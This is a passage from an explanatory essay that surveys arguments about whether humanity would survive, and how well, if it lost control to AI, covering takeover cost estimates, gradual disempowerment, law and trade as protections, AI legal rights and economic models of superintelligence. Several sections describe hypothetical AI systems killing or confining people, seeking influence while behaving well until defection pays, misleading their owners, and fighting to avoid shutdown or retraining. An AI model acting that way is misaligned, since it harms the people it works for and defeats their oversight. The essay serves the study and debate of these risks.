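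The pattern Levin describes is plausible, but it doesn't by itself contradict Greenblatt's average. The 35 percent could be an average of many takeovers that kill almost nobody and some that kill nearly everyone. The argument about resistance is stronger, especially if people could see the expansion coming while they still had working weapons, but weaker if the AI is so powerful that resistance would hardly inconvenience it.

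Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would be careful enough to weigh people against galaxies. Present systems usually defy humans because they have lapsed into something like a hallucination or a malicious persona. This could be the more serious problem for the cost argument, because an AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

### Earth, shelters or digital copies

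Greenblatt ranks three ways an AI could keep people alive, if it wanted to, by how much the AI would have to give up. The options that require smaller sacrifices would leave people with much less.

The most demanding option is to preserve Earth, though he thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI would do more of its building in space, which he guesses would delay it by less than three years and probably by less than one. People would keep the sea, the weather, the forests and their homes.

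The AI would give up less if it kept people physically alive without preserving the planet. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone inside, then resume. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month. The people inside might be healthy and well fed, but they would depend on the AI for air, and the oceans outside might have boiled away. Their situation might improve once the AI had spread through space, when giving them a whole star would take less than one part in 10²⁰ of its resources.

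Scanning people's brains and keeping only digital copies would take the fewest resources, which might be around a trillionth of what the AI has. One commenter gave an extreme estimate of what the AI would give up by keeping physical bodies alive. If a person needs 100 times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort, an advanced AI could use that matter to do more computing in one second than all of today's computers could do in about 3 billion years. An AI that reasoned this way would be unlikely to keep bodies alive. Greenblatt replied to a similar worry that a patient AI would lose the most from the initial delay, and that it would have to round people up for scanning just as it would for shelters. If so, an AI that was willing to make copies would usually be willing to provide shelters too.

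Greenblatt does not count copying as death if people consent to it, or would be fine with it on reflection, unless the AI stores the copies and never runs them. He thinks that is unlikely, because running at least some of the copies would take very few resources once they existed.

Consent might not mean much in practice. One commenter imagined an AI that offers people a choice between a basic shelter and a digital life that is a thousand times better. Most might choose the digital life, but only because the AI had taken away their previous life. Another commenter thought many religious people would rather die than become software that an AI might trade to aliens.

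Greenblatt's ranking also assumes that the AI cares mainly about humans. If it cared as much about individual whales and chimpanzees, it would have far more lives to protect, and many of the animals could not survive outside their ecosystems. The reader who raised this point thought that plans to protect most humans would then look like a much bigger sacrifice for the AI.

### Comfortable disempowerment as the default

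Nesov goes further than Christiano or Greenblatt in treating a comfortable life without power as the most likely outcome. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that good medicine, housing and schools are expensive today largely because people lack the knowledge and labour to provide them. A mature superintelligence would have all the knowledge it needed, and would run short only of matter and energy. Once it had set aside a small share of these for humans, it would have no reason to use that share badly. It could also make sure that people never threatened it, using only a fraction of that share.

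This argument requires AIs to have a slight concern for people, which Nesov calls minimal alignment, and Nesov accepts that the argument fails without it. The concern is roughly what people might feel if they discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would not want to let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took almost no effort or resources, even if we didn't want to share our government with them. Nesov thinks AIs might pick up this much concern from the human writing they are trained on, or from partly successful attempts at alignment.

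But a superintelligence might be very different from the AIs that learned from human writing. Nesov suggests that the first AIs able to develop technology without human help might fear this too, because a smarter successor might not share their goals. They might therefore enforce a pause on building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until they knew how to do it safely. The superintelligence they eventually built would share their values, including any concern for humans. One commenter expected such AIs to speed up development instead, and saw no reason to think that an AI would be as attached to its present values as many people are to theirs.

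Nesov also answers Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault. Arnault can't afford to give $77 to each of billions of strangers, Nesov argues, but humanity is a single, prominent cause, so an AI could help it without having to help countless similar cases. This weakens the analogy, though an AI might see humanity as one of a great many things it could spend a little on. Another commenter points to humanity's record with indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asks why an AI trained on human data should do better.

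The most direct objection came from a commenter who called this outcome a "very fragile equilibrium". If the AI valued people slightly less, they would die out, quickly or slowly, and if it valued them slightly more, it would give them a real share of power. Comfortable disempowerment requires a level of concern between the two, which seems to depend on luck.

How lucky it would be for an AI to care enough to keep people alive but too little to give them real influence depends on how far apart those two levels of concern are. If saving people takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, and people would begin to have real influence with a thousandth, then the AI's concern could vary by a factor of a billion without changing the outcome much. An AI that divides its resources in proportion to how much it cares about each thing could easily fall within that range. But if it puts each galaxy only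 to the use it values most, almost every level of concern leads to extinction, and the commenter is right.

Nesov's rough odds are 20 percent for extinction, 2 percent for humanity getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment, and 1 percent for a future seriously distorted in ways people would not have wanted. That leaves about 77 percent for comfortable disempowerment. Nesov thinks most of the extinction risk comes in the years before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, when a conflict with humans could still do great damage. But there might be no conflict, because people may already be handing control to AI systems voluntarily.

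## The view that people lose influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if no AI attacked them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen through ordinary decisions. Firms, governments and families would each hand a little more work to AI because it was better or cheaper, until people had little say in anything important. Bales left this possibility aside. The idea reached a wider audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

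Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, so a country that starves its farmers or drives away its engineers becomes weaker. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has had this need. AI that could do the work and the thinking would weaken both people's ability to steer these systems and the systems' need for people.

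Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that these systems have sometimes been unjust. States have seized property, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. But even the worst governments needed people to run them, and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs.

### Work and income

For over a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. People therefore do much of the producing and most of the buying. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. If AI did all these jobs, people would lose their influence as workers and, without some other income, as customers.

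Earlier machines usually left people with something harder to do. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate, and AI may take over that decision too. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, agrees with economists that there will always be some useful work for people at some wage. But he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that hiring them might not be worth the trouble, just as few employers would want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that choosing a human surgeon over a better machine would come to look reckless.

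Competition pushes firms in this direction whether or not their managers like it. A firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI takes only more computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, and few similar requirements apply to AI. As people come to expect automation, they stop investing in the skills it threatens, which makes those people easier to replace.

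Wages might be a poor warning sign of lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while automation is partial and then collapse before it is complete. Workers in the early years could therefore reasonably conclude that AI was good for them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Duvenaud imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. If it were 1,000 times larger and people received 1 percent of its income, their total income would be

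0.01 × 1,000 = 10

times what it is now. They would probably feel very prosperous, although 99 percent of the income would go elsewhere.

Life would stop being comfortable for people if the price of land or energy rose more than tenfold. Duvenaud expects a long pleasant period first, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy doubles repeatedly, until eventually something basic runs short. He described to the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, an imagined family on one acre of land whose way of life comes to seem "criminally decadent" because the energy it uses could run millions of digital minds.

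### Taxes, soldiers and officials

States have also needed their citizens, and Duvenaud says that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their people for taxes and military service helped make governments more responsive. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were still autocracies, and became democracies after about two generations.

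AI could reduce this need in several parts of the state. If machines do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the profits they generate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup, but an automated army would have no family ties to the public. AI surveillance might also let the state stop protests before they form. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complicated for citizens to follow without an AI's help.

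The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on its citizens' work. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this to states that would live on taxes from AI. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has given citizens a good deal of comfort but little political power. Those two countries therefore illustrate relative disempowerment better than destitution.

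Norway fits the argument less well. It also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and remains one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a change in the state's source of income, at least while the economy needs educated people and the state needs human officials. AI could remove both needs, so Norway's experience is only partly reassuring.

### Ideas and attachments

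Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, habits, values and art. They compare how it develops to biological evolution. Some ideas spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit a weakness. Both kinds have needed human hosts, which has limited how harmful they could become. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a now-extinct Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex.

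AI would loosen that limit because machines can now produce ideas and pass them on. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and people did most of the spreading, but the episode shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through public text.

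AI could also produce new kinds of persuasion faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took decades to learn some caution about spam, online radicalisation and addictive games. Many people would welcome AI into their private lives because it offers patience and affection that are hard to get from other people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

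Human art and ideas could flourish and still lose influence. Similarly, many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their grandparents had, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

The cultural mechanism seems the least certain of the three. People who dislike what AI culture is doing to them could pay for alternatives, perhaps without spending much. The French court read Voltaire partly because few defenders of the aristocracy were as funny. If AI makes witty writing cheap to produce, a group with 1 percent of the content budget might produce work as engaging as its opponents', and people might prefer it. The reply is that culture also shapes what people prefer, so they might not want the alternative by the time they needed it.

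### How each loss feeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which the three systems might keep each other in check, such as state regulation of markets and public pressure on governments, can also carry harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. A state that supports everyone who has lost a job makes people more dependent on it, and one that protects people from harmful AI content gains power over what they read.

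In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, the government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that stopped these payments for a month would cost the government $6.7 billion, or 6.7 percent of its annual revenue, which would give ministers good reason to negotiate.

Twenty years later, AI companies do most of the work. The government raises $300 billion, only $15 billion of it from ordinary people. The same strike would now cost the government $1.25 billion, or 0.4 percent of its revenue. Nobody is thinking of striking, though, because the government pays every citizen $10,000 a year and most are better off than their parents were.

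The AI companies then ask for cheap land and an end to the rule that a person must approve major decisions about the power grid. They pay 95 percent of the government's revenue and could move abroad, so the government agrees. Parliament cuts university budgets because graduates no longer add much to tax receipts, and fewer officials understand how the grid works. When people ask their AI assistants whether these changes are a good idea, the assistants say yes and summarise the published analysis, most of which other AI systems wrote for the companies.

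One hot summer there isn't enough electricity to cool both the flats and the data centres. The finance ministry's model shows that the data centres pay for nearly everything, including the $10,000, so they get the electricity. Voters can still elect a party that would put the flats first, but it would have to explain how it would fund the payments they live on.

This account starts with the economy, whereas *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture. People's values shape their politics, politics shapes how the economy is regulated, and weak regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which changes values again. The paper cites the effects of social media on elections and trust as evidence, though researchers disagree about how large those effects are. The loop could probably start with culture, politics or the economy.

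The story also shows a difficulty with the remedy in *Token Taxes*, which proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose interest in their citizens. Without such a tax, people who lost their jobs might have no income. But a government that depends on revenue from the tax has a strong reason to keep the AI companies happy. Who controls the money may therefore matter as much as whether the government collects it.

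### Where misalignment comes in

No AI in the story disobeyed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think that society could gradually stop serving human interests even while each system successfully pursues the goal it was given. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers may regret watching it and the people who make it may know it's bad, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses viewers, and that would still be true if every producer had an obedient AI.

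He regards loyal AI advisers as the best reason for hope, because they could warn people about the danger and help them act together. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as he thinks may have happened before the First World War. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AI that was good at organising protests against them, which would leave everyone except officials with restricted systems instead of fully loyal ones.

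If every AI obeyed its user, the result would not strictly be survival without control, because no misaligned AI would hold power. But it could turn into survival without control if the systems' values were even slightly wrong, as in a scenario described by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. In his scenario, AI and robots go from producing a tenth of GDP to producing nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire, keeping their titles while AI makes the decisions. At first almost all the systems are content to work for humans, but competitive and cultural pressures gradually change their values, and eventually they decide to follow other rules. The scenario doesn't require anyone to deceive anyone else, and it might take only years or decades.

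Barnett considers it somewhat likely that people will lose influence without a takeover, but not more likely than not, because they could ask AI to predict the problem and suggest a solution. But they might ignore the advice or fail to agree on following it.

A loyal AI would have reason to keep its values from drifting. If it tried to do what people would want after careful thought, it would also look for its own mistakes, and it could remove a new motive while it was still weak. Barnett points out that people have never managed to stop their own values from changing. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people mostly refuse to brainwash each other, whereas developers can monitor and retrain an AI. The risk of drift is greater if competition is fierce, because a firm that skips the monitoring can undercut one that pays for it.

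Christiano gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). It starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants. If a police force rewarded an AI for reducing complaints, the AI might learn to suppress them. Investors might try to do good with their profits while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

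People would fix such failures for a while, but the fixes would come to depend on AI that pursued measurable goals. Christiano thinks people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

The second half of the post is more violent. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them more influence. During a war or a natural disaster, many automated systems might fail together, and the influence-seeking systems would have no further reason to cooperate. Alternatively, there might be no visible disaster, and a general might give an order and find that nothing happened.

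Christiano explained in the comments that the slow phase could be brief, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a halfway state could last. He argued that if AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Duvenaud similarly thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a coup or a faster takeover, once much of the military runs on AI and people have lost touch with how the state works. Gradual disempowerment could therefore matter mainly because it leaves people less able to resist a takeover.

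### Kings, aristocrats and the owners of AI

Duvenaud compares humanity with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could watch the new industries grow, but other people got most of the new wealth. As far as he knows, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. Kings once had nearly absolute power, and their successors became figureheads. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money.

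These cases show that people can keep titles and property after losing real influence, but not that they lose it peacefully. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to these kings. If AI followed this pattern, it might overthrow a few governments by force, and the rest might surrender peacefully. That would be closer to a takeover than to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

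Another weakness of the comparison is that the people who displaced the aristocrats were human and needed the same things. A duke who had lost his political influence could still buy bread, because factory workers ate it too. An economy run by and for machines would have no such reason to produce food.

Wiblin objected more directly that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will flow to people, who should be richer and more powerful than ever. Aristocrats are also a poor comparison here, because many of them owned fields rather than factories, while human investors already own the AI companies.

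Duvenaud replied that setting up such protections would be a good idea, but he doubted they would hold. The owners would be a small group who produced nothing and didn't understand the economy they owned, and they would have to trust the systems running it to respect their property. But he admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. Whether law and trade would protect humans depends partly on what they could still offer or withhold.

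Two further points support his caution. First, people who can earn wages can go back to work if they lose their savings, while those who live entirely on dividends may have nothing to fall back on. Second, it is hard to own the right assets when the economy is changing fast. Most people had no practical way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic during years of rapid growth because both companies were private. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI able to replace human labour gives powerful people less reason to care about everyone else.

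In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks this argument points to some people losing power to others. He agrees that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but expects power to pass to capital owners, business executives and government officials. He sees little reason why these people would lose it too, unless their AI was misaligned.

One answer is that a president or chief executive often serves an institution more than they direct it. A leader who slowed the institution's AI might lose to a rival who didn't. Some leaders might accept a deal that kept them rich for a hundred years and let the AI do anything afterwards.

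Even so, Davidson's objection seems largely right about obedient AI, which would most likely lead to rule by a small group of humans. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it is a different problem from survival without control. The AI's owners would probably lose power too only if their systems misled them, like the advisers in Christiano's story, or drifted, as in Barnett's, or if competition were so severe that the owners had no acceptable way to use the control they still had.

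### Slow decline and sudden collapse

A gradual process could also end abruptly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

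A decisive catastrophe starts with one system that can reach almost every part of society, and it accelerates with little to slow it down. An accumulative one starts with many systems that each harm one area, such as the news or the labour market, and those harms then interact. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made people distrust almost everything they see, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

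Kasirzadeh's survivors would live among the ruins, perhaps with no AI in charge of anything, whereas in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, the electricity might stay on and the economy might keep growing. Christiano's cascade of automation failures looks similar to Kasirzadeh's scenario at first, but it leaves powerful influence-seeking systems behind, so people would have to compete with them for whatever remained.

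Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Her reply explains why a collapse might be global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Her distinction is more convincing as an account of how harms that each look manageable could combine. She hopes it will bring together researchers who study present harms, such as manipulation and surveillance, and those who worry mainly about superintelligence.

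### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. They leave out negative feedback, in which people notice a change, decide what it means and organise against it, so society appears to slide towards disaster with hardly any serious opposition.

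How people interpret AI could matter as much as what it does. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for their layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines future politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it.

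Countries may also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies. Jedlička therefore expects many paths rather than one worldwide decline. He describes a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction large enough to change how people develop or govern it, perhaps before it exists.

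Kulveit and colleagues can supply part of what he says is missing. They argue that AI would weaken strikes, boycotts, protests and revolutions, and that a country which held back on its own would fall behind its rivals. Duvenaud goes further and expects resistance to provoke repression. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and could block roads all day, governments would feel forced to restrict protest, and would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. Kasirzadeh also includes unrest, but mainly as something that deepens the collapse. In her account, regulators who watch for accumulating harm provide the correction.

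None of them explains whether resistance would come early enough, which seems to be the most important question. In the imaginary country above, a month-long strike would still cost the government about 4 percent of its annual revenue when people paid half of the taxes. A slow transition would therefore give people years to resist. But if wages rise early on, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues use, people will have the least reason to resist while their leverage is greatest, and a strike may have little effect by the time they are angry enough to hold one.

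The historical examples are also less encouraging than Jedlička's argument requires. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment remains possible and might continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and it would give the government another reason to replace its human police with machines.

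## The view that trade and law would protect people

People might live decently under AI systems that don't care about them if those systems gain more from trading with people, or from obeying shared laws, than from taking what people have. This hope is attractive because it doesn't depend on solving alignment. Its supporters disagree about what would protect people, and some admit that the protection might not last.

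### Jobs when AI is better at everything

The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), accepts that AI may one day do every task better than any human, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle behind Yudkowsky's example of hot dogs and buns. In Smith's example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Society gets $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI would in that role.

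This works because computing power is limited and people don't use any of it to think. Smith argues that cheaper chips wouldn't change the conclusion, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI and it would still be wasteful to use it for tasks that people could do.

Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but not whether the job pays enough to live on. In the example, nobody would pay the doctor more than $200 for the hour. If demand from data centres had raised energy prices until an hour's worth of food, heating and rent cost $250, the doctor would have work but could not afford all of them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also points out that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or wages above subsistence.

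Smith recognises that AI could compete with people for resources. Only AI needs computing power, but both need energy and land. If more energy could always be turned into more AI, letting people starve might be profitable. Smith compares this to a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions. Cash crops may have made the famine worse, because markets sent local resources to richer buyers far away.

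Smith offers two reassurances. First, making chips takes much more than energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, although energy prices have changed little. Second, governments could limit AI's energy use. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. However, the cost of factories might stop being an obstacle in an industrial expansion where machines build them, and limits on energy use would require governments that still have power over AI. Smith also assumes that people would own the AI and collect its profits. His argument is therefore much weaker if people have already lost control.

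### Shared law and property

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares humanity's future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees care more about low prices and neighbours who won't rob them than about whether the locals share their values or want to hire them. Hanson thinks people could live on what they own, without needing jobs, if the robots used the same law to keep peace with people as they used among themselves. In a vast, rich universe, even a small share of the wealth should buy a comfortable life, though people wouldn't have a central role in events.

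Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties keep the peace between people very different from each other. They work as long as each side can understand the other and predict what it will do. But Hanson lists being outbid by the rich as a remaining fear. For example, a retiree whose rent rises a hundredfold may lose their flat even if everyone obeys the law.

It is also unclear why the robots would keep obeying a law that protected people. Hanson concedes in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that a majority could agree to enslave or exterminate a small group, and that we could do this to retirees today. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* discusses whether the reasons we don't would also apply to robots. Some might apply to any society with laws. For example, if a majority seized one group's property, every other group might wonder whether it was next.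 Other reasons, such as empathy, are specifically human. Most workers also have a reason to protect retirees because they have parents and expect to retire themselves, but AIs have no similar reason to protect humans because they don't expect to become human.

The general reasons would protect people only if robots saw an attack on human property as a threat to their own. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with hens' eggs suggests that robots would not see it that way.

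One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* asked why, if we could build robots to value obeying the law, we wouldn't give them other good values too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responds to a similar proposal from the philosopher David Chalmers by arguing that contracts are easier to manage than values. Older generations could pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties, which he considers safer and more workable than trying to prove that no later AI will ever develop bad values. His argument seems right while the older generation can still take a contract breaker to court, but less convincing once the younger generation runs the courts.

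### Legal rights for AI systems

Under present law, a misaligned AI has nothing to lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI system is its developer's property. The developer will want to shut down or retrain a system that pursues its own goals, and the police and courts will support the developer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable people first, and people who foresee that have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs:

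| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each. They would have got 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

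Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted is an obvious remedy, but whether it works depends on the exact numbers in the model. In one version, the right makes obedience worth 1,500 to an AI that people exploit, so the AI no longer gains by fighting. People get 3,500, still more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI the 1,000 it would need without dropping below 3,000 themselves. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise not to delete it, because people would gain by breaking it.

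Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The contracts would be small and frequent. For instance, people might trade computing power for an AI's cure for a cancer. Each deal would leave both sides slightly better off, and over time the expected gains from further trade would exceed anything either side could seize. Salib and Goldstein don't suggest a contract in which humans and AI promise not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Fines could also deter AI systems, because they would have property to lose.

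With the payoffs in the table, trade would make peace the best outcome for each side only if it added more than 2,000 to the value of peace. If it added 100 a year, this would take just over 20 years. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better by attacking, because it would get 1,000 instead of 0. Peace therefore also depends on each side believing that the other prefers peace.

The proposal covers AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would run a serious risk by trying. This range is close to Bales's Goldilocks zone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that much stronger systems may not need people or have reason to fear them, but think comparative advantage could keep people useful for longer than many expect.

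### Four situations with a superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Thompson considers the harder case of an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

In the first situation, people can still punish theft by the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity. The threat is credible only if the punishment costs people less than the theft does. If punishing the AI costs $2 million, people will do it over the theft of $10 million of zinc but probably not over the theft of $1 million. People might therefore tolerate small thefts by the AI, much as societies tolerate some shoplifting.

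In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but rival AIs control other territory. If it takes everything, people will move part of their production to a rival that takes less. This gives the first AI a reason to take only some of the zinc. The protection fails if the AIs collude or people cannot leave.

The third situation has a single ruler and no escape. The AI can take everything now, but people will then have little reason, and perhaps little ability, to produce much later. Or it can tax them, leaving enough that they keep working. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year from taxation. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience: a gain next year is worth δ times as much to the AI as the same gain this year. Taxing forever is then worth T/(1 − δ), and taking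 everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI prefers to tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the discounted difference between what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything and what it gets in each later year. The right-hand side is what it gives up in the first year by taxing instead. Suppose that taking everything yields 100 in the first year and 5 in every later year, while taxation yields 30 every year. The AI will tax people if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If δ is 0.9, taxation is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 145. If δ is 0.5, taxation is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 105.

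Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough not to steal, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more likely to steal. But a long possible lifespan doesn't guarantee patience. An AI that saw a 30 percent chance each year of losing its territory to a rival would have a δ of at most 0.7, which is too low in this example. Competition between AIs could therefore endanger people who can't move, even though it could protect those who can.

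Taxation could also amount to slavery. Thompson argues that a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. This would give some protection to a skilled miner, but none to someone too old or ill to work.

In the fourth situation, the AI has only one chance to take from people. They can respond by producing just enough to live on, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it wants more, it must pay in advance. It will pay if β ≥ I/E, where β is the discount factor for the wait, I is what it would gain by ignoring people and working elsewhere, and E is what it gains from the trade. If E is 50 and I is 40, β must be at least 0.8. In Thompson's model, people who are paid in advance do better than people who are taxed forever, although he presents this situation as the bleakest. They do better only if the AI doesn't take its payment back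 once it has the zinc, an option the model leaves out.

All four situations assume that human output stays worth having. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, since a superintelligence might gain more from other work than from mining zinc. But if machines could run the same mines at a profit of 60 a year, an AI that took everything would get 60 in each later year instead of 5, which is twice what it gets from taxation. The condition would then require a δ of at least 70/40, or 1.75. Since δ can't be more than 1, the AI would take the mines however patient it was.

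### When AI no longer needs people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows how this problem grows as AI becomes less dependent on people. Mohseni uses a model to examine whether a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI existed.

A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the two failed to agree, which economists call its disagreement point. That can be less than it had before the other side arrived. For example, a village might live by fishing until a factory upstream takes so much water that the catch falls by half. The factory's owner then offers the villagers jobs worth 60 percent of their old catch, and they accept because 60 percent is better than 50. Nobody has used force and both sides gain from the deal, but the villagers are worse off than if the factory had never come.

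In Mohseni's model, people and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. People's leverage comes from the AI's need for their help and from any damage they could do to it if bargaining failed.

Suppose first that people can't do any damage and that the AI doesn't care about them. An AI with an independence of 0.7 gains 30 percent of its full output from human cooperation, so it will give up at most 30 percent of the resources. People may need less than that, because if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, a tenth of them is enough to maintain people's old welfare. Both sides can then gain from trade as long as independence is below 0.9. At 0.95, the AI would offer at most 5 percent of the resources, half of what people need.

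The limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability raises what it can make with people and without them in the same proportion. Smith's argument from comparative advantage shows that people add something, so independence is below 1, but Mohseni argues that they must add enough to cover the share they need. Rival AIs might bid against each other for human help, but this wouldn't raise the limit, because none would offer more than that help was worth.

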